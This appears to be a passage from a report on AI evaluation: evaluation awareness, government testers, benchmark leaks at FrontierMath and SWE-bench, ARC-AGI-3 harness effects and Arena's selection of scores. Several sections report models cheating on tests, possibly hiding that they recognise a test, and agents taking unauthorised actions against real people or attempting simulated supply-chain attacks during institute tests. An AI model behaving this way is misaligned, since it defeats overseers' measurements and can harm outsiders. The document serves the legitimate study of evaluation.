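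OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve METR's report. METR said it had changed no conclusions as a result, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

### When a model knows it is being tested

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, is a problem for any test of how a model behaves, because a model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test would still pass.

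Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the tasks it classifies as real and never in those it identifies as tests. If it identifies nine out of ten tests, evaluators will see it misbehave in only 0.5% of them. Tests can also overstate misbehaviour, because a model may be more careless in tasks it identifies as having no real consequences.

Evaluators usually detect this awareness by reading the model's chain of thought. Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned in 16% of samples that it might be in an alignment test, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model might have recognised fewer tests. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that it could also have recognised them without writing it down, which would be worse.

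OpenAI's own results also make it hard to claim that GPT-5.6 Sol simply thought less about being tested. OpenAI measured "metagaming", any reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model, and found slightly more of it in GPT-5.6 Sol than in GPT-5.5. Metagaming is a broader category than evaluation awareness, and the tests were different, so the two findings may both be right.

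Some evidence points against deliberate concealment. OpenAI asked the models to follow rules about how they wrote their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. When the chain of thought was about 5,000 tokens long, GPT-5.6 Sol followed the rules only 1.3% of the time, up from 0.4% for GPT-5.5. However, training might lead a model to stop writing down some thoughts even if it can't do so on request.

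A model can also recognise a test without working out how to pass it. In one of Apollo's tests for sandbagging, the model was completely wrong about the test's purpose in about 70% of samples. Such mistakes make the results harder to interpret, but they do not necessarily make the model look safer than it is.

### Attempts to solve the problem

The most promising remedy so far is to build tests from real conversations. OpenAI does this with a method it calls deployment simulation. It takes past conversations with an older model, removes the last answer from each and has the new model write a replacement. OpenAI found almost no metagaming in these simulations. When it compared simulated GPT-5.5 conversations with the model's real ones, the estimated rates of forbidden content were typically off by a factor of only 1.2.

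The method works best for common behaviour, because a sample of ordinary conversations may contain no opportunity for the rare, dangerous behaviour that worries an evaluator most. It also depends on records that only the developer has. An outside tester would have to ask for them, as researchers did when they used real prompts and code to make Anthropic's automated audits more realistic.

Evaluators can also try to hide who they are. In April 2026, the British institute described an experiment in which it ran an AI agent, OpenClaw, in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate the agent. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred one operator's identity and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

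Giving agents more access to the real world during tests also carries risks. In August 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed an incident in hacking tests where agents had access to the open internet and some safety filters were switched off. Its *Incident Report* says the institute chose these permissive conditions to find out what the models could do. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

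The institute did not think anyone had been harmed, but Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the institute had not anticipated behaviour this severe. In October it announced tighter security for its tests. A sealed environment protects outsiders but gives a model more clues that it is being tested.

Another approach is to rely less on tests and more on monitoring models in real work. The British institute now has a team that attacks the systems developers use to monitor their own agents, much as METR's David Rein did at Anthropic and OpenAI. Monitoring doesn't require a convincing imitation of real work, but it finds dangerous behaviour only after a model has had a real opportunity to engage in it.

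### Public or private testers?

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared auditing in nine cases from other industries, including aviation safety and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, but did not measure which arrangements work best. Governments tended to do more of the auditing themselves where the risks were severe and the information sensitive. The paper therefore recommends that public bodies take part directly in AI evaluations that need deep access, and leave black-box tests and audits of company governance to private firms under public oversight.

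The strongest argument for government testers is that people with security clearances can test a model against what intelligence agencies know about weapons or foreign hackers. Trump's order calls for a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The drawback is that outsiders can't check a secret test.

Government testers do not need developers' money, but they answer to politicians, who may want a model released quickly for economic reasons or held back for political ones. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the American centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), a version of the same Associated Press story, adds that the centre is tiny, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Stein and colleagues estimated that a public body in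 a country the size of the United States might need hundreds of staff to do this work.

None of this proves that politics has changed a test result. But if the centre publishes nothing, outsiders have no way to find out.

The British institute has been much more open. In September 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. Such attacks tamper with software that other people will install. The institute published this finding even though it depends on OpenAI's cooperation for early access.

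Cooperation with government testers is voluntary in both countries, but an American developer that refuses a request from the US government has to consider what the Commerce Department did to Anthropic. Britain has no comparable power over companies based in California, so its institute depends on their goodwill almost as much as METR does.

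## Benchmarks with secret questions: FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3

METR could not get a reliable time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated during the test. A benchmark can also fail before the test begins, if the developer has seen the questions or its model learned the answers in training. In most of the earlier cases, evaluators wanted more information from companies. Benchmark makers need to limit how much of their questions companies see, which is difficult when a company has paid for the questions or when the questions have to pass through its servers.

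### From a question to a score

FrontierMath is a set of hard math questions from the research organisation Epoch AI. According to a contributor's account in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), every answer in Tier 4, the hardest level, had to be a single exact number of at least roughly 20 digits. A program can mark such an answer instantly, and a lucky guess is almost impossible. But a correct number doesn't show that the reasoning behind it was sound, a limitation that *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) raises about math benchmarks in general.

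A benchmark's maker also has to check that the tasks are possible. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games without instructions, made by the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit. The foundation tested the games on members of the public and dropped or revised any that were too difficult. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, at least two people beat each remaining game, so a model's low score can't be blamed on impossible games.

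The benchmark's maker then puts some tasks in a held-out set, which developers are not supposed to see. The maker usually publishes a few others to show the format.

A model also needs a harness, which is the software, tools, prompts and budget it uses to take the test. The budget alone can change a score considerably. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, an earlier ARC Prize benchmark, within a $10,000 spending limit. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that a version using 172 times as much compute scored 87.5%.

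Models give different answers on different attempts, so a careful tester runs each one several times and reports the average with an error bar. Repeated runs multiply the cost, so many testers run each model only once.

### Who owned the FrontierMath questions

Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024, when the best models could solve about 2% of it. On 20 December OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 25.2%. Around the same time, Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

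The public did not learn the extent of OpenAI's rights to FrontierMath until January 2025, when Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 questions and owned all of them. It also had the solutions to all but a held-out set of 50, for which it would receive only the question text. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions with anyone else. Unlike its competitors, OpenAI could therefore practise on most of the test.

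The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* cites a claim that more than 60 of the mathematicians who wrote the questions did not know about OpenAI's role even after the o3 announcement. The claim came from a contractor's post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, which started the controversy. The contractor thought most contributors had expected Epoch to keep the questions and answers private and to be the only one running the test.

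Epoch's contract barred it from naming OpenAI without permission, but Epoch acknowledged that it could have told contributors that an AI company was paying. Epoch promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they took part, and to publish the same information, though it did not change who owned the questions.

OpenAI and Epoch also said they had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train models on the questions, according to *Thinking Machines* (2025). Outsiders can't check whether a company has kept such a promise. Even a company that kept it could use the questions in other ways, such as testing several versions of a model on them and releasing the one that scored best.

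The held-out set offers some protection, but Epoch was still finalising it in January 2025, after OpenAI had announced the o3 score. It also has only 50 questions. Suppose a model can solve 25% of FrontierMath questions without having seen them, and Epoch compares its score on the held-out set with its score on the other 250 questions. Chance alone would often produce a gap of 7 percentage points, and sometimes 13. The comparison could expose a model that had memorised most of the answers, but it would probably miss a five-point gain.

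Epoch was fairly independent by the measures that matter most for an auditor, since it could choose its methods and publish its findings. Its weakness was that it had sold the benchmark questions to one of the companies whose models it evaluated.

### Two scores for o3

Epoch tested the o3 model that OpenAI released in April 2025 and got a score of about 10%, far below the 25.2% announced the previous December.

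Chance does not explain the difference. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a score of 25% on 300 questions, that is √(0.25 × 0.75 / 300) = 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points, so the true figure would probably lie between 20% and 30%. For a score of 10%, the standard error is about 1.7 points. The standard error of the difference is therefore about 3 points (√(2.5² + 1.7²) ≈ 3.0), and the actual difference was five times that. An early version of the benchmark had fewer questions, but even with 180, the standard error of the December score would have been only 3.2 points.

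One likely reason is that the two tests used different models. ARC Prize reported that OpenAI had confirmed the released o3 was not the version ARC Prize tested in December. OpenAI may also have given the December version more compute or a better harness, and the questions may have differed.

OpenAI's access to the questions is a weaker explanation for the gap, because if the company had trained on the answers, the released model would probably have benefited too. The access is still a reason to be cautious about both scores.

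The December figure did not describe a product anyone could use. According to *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, no model had reached 25% in Epoch's results by September 2025. GPT-5 came closest with 24.83%, and o3 was fifth.

### From 2% to 98%

OpenAI paid Epoch to add a harder set of questions, Tier 4, which has 50 problems meant to resemble short research projects. Google's *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes Epoch's test of a Google system on these problems. Epoch's staff entered the problems and collected the answers, and the system's developers did not see the problems or watch it work. The system solved 23 of the 48 problems left after Epoch excluded two published samples. The problems still went through Google's software, so their secrecy depended partly on Google not looking at them. The developers also set no limit on computing,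 which makes the result hard to compare with those of models run under a fixed computing limit.

By September 2026 Tier 4 was nearly solved. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the tier's second version. OpenAI published that figure itself and had funded the benchmark, but the improvement is real. The same announcement says the model had helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, whose answers nobody could have leaked. Tier 4 no longer distinguishes the best models from one another.

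### How ARC Prize verifies a score

The ARC Prize Foundation also takes money from AI companies, but as donations, which give donors no ownership of the tasks. In its testing policy, the foundation promises to disclose every donor, keep hidden tasks from sponsors, and not let sponsors delay a result. Staff and board members with a financial interest in a company must stay out of decisions about testing it. If the foundation tests a model before release, it must publish the result within 30 days of the release. Three academics review the policy, though not each result.

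A score counts as verified only if the foundation ran the test on hidden tasks. The foundation can't hide them completely, because commercial models run on their developers' servers and the tasks must be sent there. It requires developers to agree not to retain the data, and calls these tasks "semi-private" because some may leak anyway. It keeps a separate, fully private set for a competition, and releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year so that old leaks stop being useful.

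Comparing a model's scores on public and hidden tasks gives a rough check for leaks and memorisation. In ARC-AGI-3 the public games are harder, so a model should score higher on the hidden ones. In July 2026, however, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the hidden ones. Developers may have tuned the model on games like the public ones. The gap could also be luck, and it is well within the 15 points that the foundation allows when it checks outside submissions.

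The foundation does not always follow its own cost limit. Its policy caps each run on hidden tasks at $10,000, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* states that it shows only systems that cost less than that. But ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists runs that cost between about $17,000 and $50,000. The foundation published these costs, so readers can see the discrepancy, but a developer whose model was cut off at $10,000 could reasonably complain.

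### Why one model scored both 100% and 70.3%

An ARC-AGI-3 score depends on how many actions a model needs to complete each level, compared with people playing for the first time. The comparison data came from about 500 members of the public. A score of 100% means completing every level of every game at least as efficiently as the human baseline (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among people who finished it, so it excludes everyone who gave up. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

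When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%. OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% in July, so it looked at how the model had played. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to the harness, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its earlier moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves. Once the record became too long, the model also lost the oldest moves.

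OpenAI reran the public games with two settings from its own products. One kept the model's reasoning, and the other summarised old material instead of deleting it. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much.

ARC Prize replied that it tested every model without provider-specific settings to keep the comparison fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. It had good reason to distrust special harnesses, because a programmer can build much of the solution into one. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes a handmade harness with which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Zeng and colleagues reported about 99% on the public games with their own harness, but they reran low-scoring games with another model and kept the better result.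 ARC Prize has not verified their score.

OpenAI's settings, by contrast, gave the model a better memory but no advice about the games. In September 2026 ARC Prize began reporting results from two harnesses. Its standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward any notes it writes. The "provider adapter" adds the developer's own features for storing reasoning and summarising long conversations.

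| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The standard scores for the last three models come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which does not label the harness. This is almost certainly an adapter score, because it is so far above the standard score.

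GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard harness, where every model has the same basic tools and must decide for itself what to write down. Its 100% score, from November 2026, used an adapter with memory features that OpenAI built for it. The order of the models depends on the setup. Claude Fable 5.2 leads by almost 11 points on the standard harness, while GPT-6.2 Astra is slightly ahead with the adapter.

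A researcher comparing models has reason to prefer the standard score. The adapter score better shows what an AI agent could do in practice, including harm, because customers use models with these features switched on. An official who saw only the 7.8% in July would have underestimated what GPT-5.6 Sol could learn to do in an unfamiliar setting.

Small differences between adapter scores mean little. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra once at each of six levels of reasoning effort, and the scores ranged from 96.7% to 99.9%. The highest score did not come from the highest effort, so chance may explain some of the variation. OpenAI advertised the 99.9%. Reporting the best of several runs tends to exaggerate a model's ability, which is also a problem on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking.

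In the standard runs, GPT-6 Astra oddly scored higher with no reasoning effort (35.2%) than with low effort (17.5%). Perhaps a little reasoning makes the model overconfident in these games, or perhaps one of the runs was unusual. Repeating the runs would help settle this, but they cost about $50,000 and $38,000.

Even a perfect score leaves much untested, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most work. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI used the 99.9% score to announce the era of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but said it was not claiming the model was AGI.

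### SWE-bench Verified and the cost of public tasks

SWE-bench Verified shows what can happen when a benchmark's tasks are public. OpenAI published it in August 2024 as a repaired version of an older benchmark. Each task gives a model a real bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model has to change the code to fix the bug, and automatic tests that it can't see check whether the change works. Three experienced programmers reviewed each of 1,699 original tasks, and OpenAI kept 500.

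In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and urged other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites faulty tests and leaked answers as the reasons.

To look for faulty tests, OpenAI selected 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers examine each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%. In about a third of the 138 tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One task required a function named `get_annotation`, but that name did not appear in the bug report, so a program that fixed the bug with a differently named function would fail. In nearly a fifth, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked the model to add.

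The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 had trouble with. It amounts to about 82 faulty tasks out of 500, or 16% of the whole benchmark. If the other tasks were sound, a model that had never seen the answers would probably score at most about 84%. The record was already 80.9%, so the benchmark had little room left to measure progress.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a setting that the task did not clearly specify. The model's chain of thought showed that it had memorized the setting from the project's release notes.

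OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, including one from Anthropic and one from Google, about the tasks. All three reproduced details of the published fixes or task descriptions. Gemini 3 Flash produced one task's wording and exact fix from little more than the task's ID number. The models had therefore seen some of the answers, but this test can't measure how much that raised their scores.

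Bad tests lower models' scores, and leaked answers raise them. Correcting the scores requires knowing how much each model has memorized, which probably differs from one developer to another.

OpenAI had created the benchmark and competed on it, so it was not a neutral judge. But its evidence counts against its own model as well as the others, and anyone can check the examples. Epoch AI, which does not sell models, also labels the benchmark "Flawed" and uses only 484 of its tasks (*SWE-bench Verified*).

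The faults could affect safety decisions as well as marketing. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the company used programming ability to help judge whether a model had reached a "medium" risk of acting autonomously. Tests that reject correct solutions could make a model seem safer than it is.

One advantage of public tasks is that outsiders can find the mistakes. Anyone can read the bug report and see that `get_annotation` is missing. If a FrontierMath question had a wrong answer, hardly anyone outside Epoch and OpenAI could notice. OpenAI now recommends privately written tasks, which would reduce leaks but require readers to trust the people who wrote and checked them.

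### Artificial Analysis and its index

Most people who choose an AI model don't study individual benchmarks. Many use a combined ranking, such as the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis. The company tests models itself and publishes the results for free. It earns money by selling more detailed research to businesses and running private tests for clients, including some AI companies. This gives it a conflict of interest similar to a commercial auditor's, because it may be ranking its own customers.

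Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second, behind Claude Fable 5.2 and ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon (60 points) and Claude Opus 5.5 (59). The company also publishes results for physics, factual knowledge, scientific research and robotics, and compares what models cost to run. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol matched September's GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task, which may matter more to a buyer than a few points on the index.

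Combining several tests into one score requires someone to decide how much each test counts, and that decision can change how models rank. Suppose one model scores 80 in math and 40 in programming, while another scores 60 and 58. With equal weights, the first model wins by 60 to 59. If programming counts for 60% of the total, the second wins by 58.8 to 56. A company that wants a model to write software should look at the programming scores and ignore the first model's one-point lead.

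## Chatbot Arena and the selection of winning scores

The maker of a combined index has to choose the tests and their weights. On Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena, visitors ask AI models their own questions and vote on the answers. The site began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It has no answer key to leak, but developers can still improve their scores by entering many versions of a model and publishing only the best score.

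### How votes become ratings

A visitor types a prompt and gets answers from two models, labelled A and B. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains that the visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one model, declaring a tie or marking both answers as bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so a model can't win on its reputation.

Counting wins would be unfair to a model that happened to face strong opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each competitor a rating. The chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two ratings. If model A has rating *a* and model B has rating *b*, then, leaving ties aside:

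P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*b* − *a*)/400))

If A's rating is 1300 and B's is 1200, the exponent is −100/400 = −0.25, and 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, so A should win 1/1.56, or 64%, of their contests. With a 20-point lead, A would win about 53%. Arena's software finds the ratings that best fit all the votes, so it can rank models that voters have never compared directly.

### The luckiest of 27 versions

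Before releasing a model, a developer usually has several candidate versions. Arena lets the developer enter them under code names, see their scores privately and withdraw them. Only versions the developer releases can appear on the public ranking.

This exaggerates scores even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose a developer enters 27 versions that all deserve a rating of 1300, and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the highest of the 27 scores will be about two standard deviations above the true rating, or about 1320.

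| Equally good versions tested | Average exaggeration of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |
| 50 | 22 points |

An error of 10 points is realistic for a model with about 1,200 votes against evenly matched opponents. Four times as many votes would halve both the error and the exaggeration.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) report in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta tested 27 private versions in March 2025, just before releasing its Llama 4 models. They analysed about two million votes on 243 models from 42 developers. Arena had removed private versions from the data it released, so they also collected about 5,800 contests from the website and asked each anonymous model who had made it. They found ten private versions from Google and none from universities. Models can be wrong about who made them, so these counts are approximate.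 Another 16 versions from Meta were on Arena's separate ranking for image questions.

Singh and colleagues also tried private testing themselves. They entered two identical copies of a small model, which scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different candidate versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, and nine models ranked between them.

Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere, a developer that competes on Arena. They disclosed this, and their complaint began with the treatment of one of Cohere's own models.

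### The Llama 4 that Meta did not release

In April 2025 Meta announced that Llama 4 Maverick had scored 1417 on Arena, which put it second, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The score belonged to an "experimental chat version" that differed from the one Meta had released. The programmer Simon Willison acknowledged in *Initial impressions of Llama 4* that he had at first missed this detail in the announcement.

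Arena then tested the released version of Maverick. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that it ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and quotes a user who found it in 32nd place.

Meta said it experimented with many versions. heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Arena did not expressly forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled this one "Experimental". Arena said in a statement, reproduced in Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. Arena promised to tighten its policies and released more than 2,000 of the model's contests for the public to inspect.

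This was a more serious problem than a lucky score, which new votes gradually correct. Customers could not have learned how good the released version was from any number of votes for the experimental one.

### Who gets the questions

A developer that runs its model on its own servers receives every prompt Arena visitors send it. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models combined had received 29.7%. Developers get extra prompts from private versions, and Arena also showed some models far more often than others. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34% of contests, while the startup Reka's models never exceeded 3.3%.

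Old prompts are useful because visitors submit some of them again. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the December 2024 prompts they examined reappeared word for word in January.

To estimate how much Arena data could help, they trained three copies of a small Cohere model, changing only the share of Arena data in the training. They then compared the copies' answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena's visitors, with GPT-4o as the judge. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

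| Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, but general knowledge did not improve. The copies trained on Arena data seem to have become better at the kind of conversation that Arena's visitors want. That helps people who want similar conversations, but it might not help a hospital or an accountant.

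Singh and colleagues also found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. This can distort the ratings because Arena compares models partly through their results against shared opponents, and visitors' questions change over time. A model that Arena retired when most prompts were in English may have a misleading rating once many are in Russian or Chinese.

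### Arena's reply

Arena answered the paper point by point.

| Criticism | Arena's answer |
|---|---|
| Testing many versions can add 100 points to a score | The simulation behind this figure assumed an arbitrary spread of scores. The real gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and new votes erase it |
| Identical copies got different scores | The margins of error overlap, so the difference is noise |
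| Large developers get special treatment under an unstated policy | The policy has been public since March 2024, and any developer can test versions if Arena has capacity. Cohere tested nine models in early 2025 |
| Open models make up only 8.8% | This leaves out open-weight models such as Llama. The full figure is 40.9% |
| Arena data can improve performance by 112% | The experiment used fixed prompts and an AI judge, not Arena's voters |
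| Some developers' models appear more often | Arena shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience |

Arena was right that the 100-point figure was poorly supported. The paper is inconsistent, giving a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena's estimate implies a random error of about 5 points per version, so picking the highest score from 27 equally good versions would exaggerate it by about 10 points. A 10-point difference would win a model only about one extra vote in a hundred, but it can still change the order when many models have similar scores.

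*Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical note on the simulation, separates the benefit of luck from the benefit of finding a truly better version. It argues that one purpose of a benchmark is to help developers find their best model. This is a fair defence if the developer then releases that model. But the winner is the version Arena's voters like best, which may not be the most accurate, and a developer that enters only one version can't select among several.

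The answer about identical copies is correct, but it does not refute the criticism. A developer can exploit random differences if it can discard the copy that scored 1052 and publish the score of 1069.

New votes reduce the exaggeration, but perhaps more slowly than Arena suggests. If a model has 3,000 votes from private testing and receives 2,000 more after its release, and all of them count equally, three-fifths of the original exaggeration remains. The developer will also have announced the model's rank by then.

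The dispute about open models is partly about definitions. The paper counts fully open-source models (8.9% of the data) separately from open-weight models (29.7%). Together they make up 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure.

Arena's objection to the training experiment has some merit. Singh and colleagues point out that ArenaHard's rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's own, but this correlation might not hold for a model trained on Arena's prompts.

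### What Arena changed

Arena accepted three of the criticisms, at least in part. It agreed to state explicitly that every developer could test several versions, list the models it had retired, and mark some scores as provisional. The first promise suggests the existing policy had not made the option clear to everyone.

Its rules have changed several times since:

- In May 2025, LMArena (2025), as the site was then called, began marking a score as provisional if the developer had tested more than ten versions at once. The mark stayed until the released model had 2,000 new votes.
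- In June 2025 it introduced a public list of retired models.
- By April 2026, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the mark applied to any released model that had gone through anonymous testing. The policy no longer said how many new votes were enough.
- The same policy let developers list a model up to two weeks before its public release, but only if they confirmed in writing that the two versions were identical. Arena removes the model if they turn out to differ.
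- Arena now shows the best and worst rank that each model could plausibly have, given the margins of error.

The written confirmation directly addresses the Llama 4 problem, but when the model runs on the developer's servers, Arena must largely trust that the confirmation is true.

Arena did not adopt the two recommendations from Singh and colleagues that would have done the most to limit selection: publishing every private score and capping the number of private versions, for example at three at a time. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test multiple versions and withdraw them.

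Arena also seems to have become less open with its data. In May 2025 it promised to publish all the votes behind the public ranking from that July, so anyone could reproduce the ranking. Its current policy mentions only "a fraction of the data", and its *FAQ* says it shares a portion of the votes. Arena has published its ranking software, but outsiders also need all the votes to recompute the ranking exactly.

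### What voters reward

Even with perfectly fair rules, Arena would measure which answers people prefer, and visitors often don't know the answers to their own questions. A long, well-organised reply can look more reliable to them than a short, correct one.

The contests that Arena released after the Llama 4 episode show how a developer might take advantage of this. The Decoder (2025) found that the experimental version consistently gave longer answers, with more formatting and frequent emoticons. The released version ranked much lower, which suggests that Meta's customisation won many votes, though the two versions may have differed in more than style.

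There is also evidence that voters respond to substance. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) analysed the site's first 240,000 votes and found that they agreed well with experts' judgements. Several of these researchers ran the site, so they had an interest in that result. Voters and experts could also agree partly because both favour attractive formatting.

In August 2024 LMSYS, the research group that ran the site, introduced a correction called style control, which adjusts for an answer's length and its numbers of headings, bold passages and lists (LMSYS, 2024). The correction adds a term for each of these features to the Bradley-Terry calculation and estimates from the votes how much each one helps an answer win.

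For example, suppose model A leads model B by 30 points in the ordinary ranking and usually writes longer answers. If style control attributes 40 points to A's extra length and removes them, A falls 10 points behind B.

The correction can remove too much or too little. Some answers are longer because they contain more useful information, and the calculation cannot fully separate that from padding. It also misses features that nobody has measured, and the original four did not include emoticons, a confident tone or flattery. A model that praised a visitor's mistaken idea in a short, plain paragraph would keep any votes it gained from the praise. This worry is plausible, but Arena's published results do not show how many votes flattery wins.

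Arena has continued to find biases. In 2026 it began turning some ordinary chats into contests partway through. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that voters in these contests favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena added a term to the calculation for each bias.

Adjusting the votes can't make the voters or their questions typical. Singh and colleagues cite a sample of 33,000 conversations that included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. Arena's visitors include many software developers, who may prefer different answers than teachers or nurses would.

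In July 2026 Arena also launched AutoEvals. According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, it ranks models with reward models trained on millions of visitors' preferences. This is probably faster than collecting votes, but a program that predicts votes can learn the voters' biases and add quirks of its own. Anthropic's auditing game showed that a chatbot can learn to exploit such quirks.

### A referee with paying players

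In September 2024 the project moved to its own website. LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024) said the move would give it more independence. When it became a company the next year, LMArena wrote that it had not "fully worked out the business model", but that AI companies wanted neutral evaluation. It raised $100 million in May 2025 and began selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses that September.

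| Date | New investment | Valuation | Annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | $150 million | $1.7 billion | $30 million |
| October 2026 | $200 million | $3.1 billion | More than $100 million |

The October figures come from *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the revenue to the paid evaluation service. Annualised revenue is projected from a recent period to a full year, so Arena has not necessarily collected $100 million.

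The title of TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks* sums up the conflict of interest. Coverage of the October round and SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026), which covers January's, do not name OpenAI, Google or Anthropic among the investors, so the most visible conflict comes from customers' fees. A developer unhappy with its rank could stop buying evaluations, much as a Gujarat factory could hire a more lenient auditor.

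When it launched the paid service, LMArena promised to:

- evaluate every model by the same method, regardless of commercial interest
- keep the public ranking free
- reserve a sizable share of contests for public and open-source models
- keep key datasets public
- offer flexible prices to nonprofits and makers of open-weight models.

Arena's customers may gain an advantage in its ranking even if the voting treats all models equally. Arena sells developers detailed analysis of how people respond to their models, with samples of the feedback, to help them improve the models. The same information can help them win more votes in Arena's public ranking. Singh and colleagues had complained that large developers learned more from Arena's volunteers than small ones did. The paid service could widen that gap, although discounts may help some small developers.

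In October 2026 Arena also began to rank models on safety with its Alignment Index, which measures how often AI agents in real sessions act without permission, attribute information to the wrong source or falsely report that they have finished a task. According to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report, several OpenAI models were near the top of the preliminary ranking, while Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth and Claude Fable ninth. Arena said the world needed a neutral third party to check whether AI was safe in real use, and that it was starting to take on that role.

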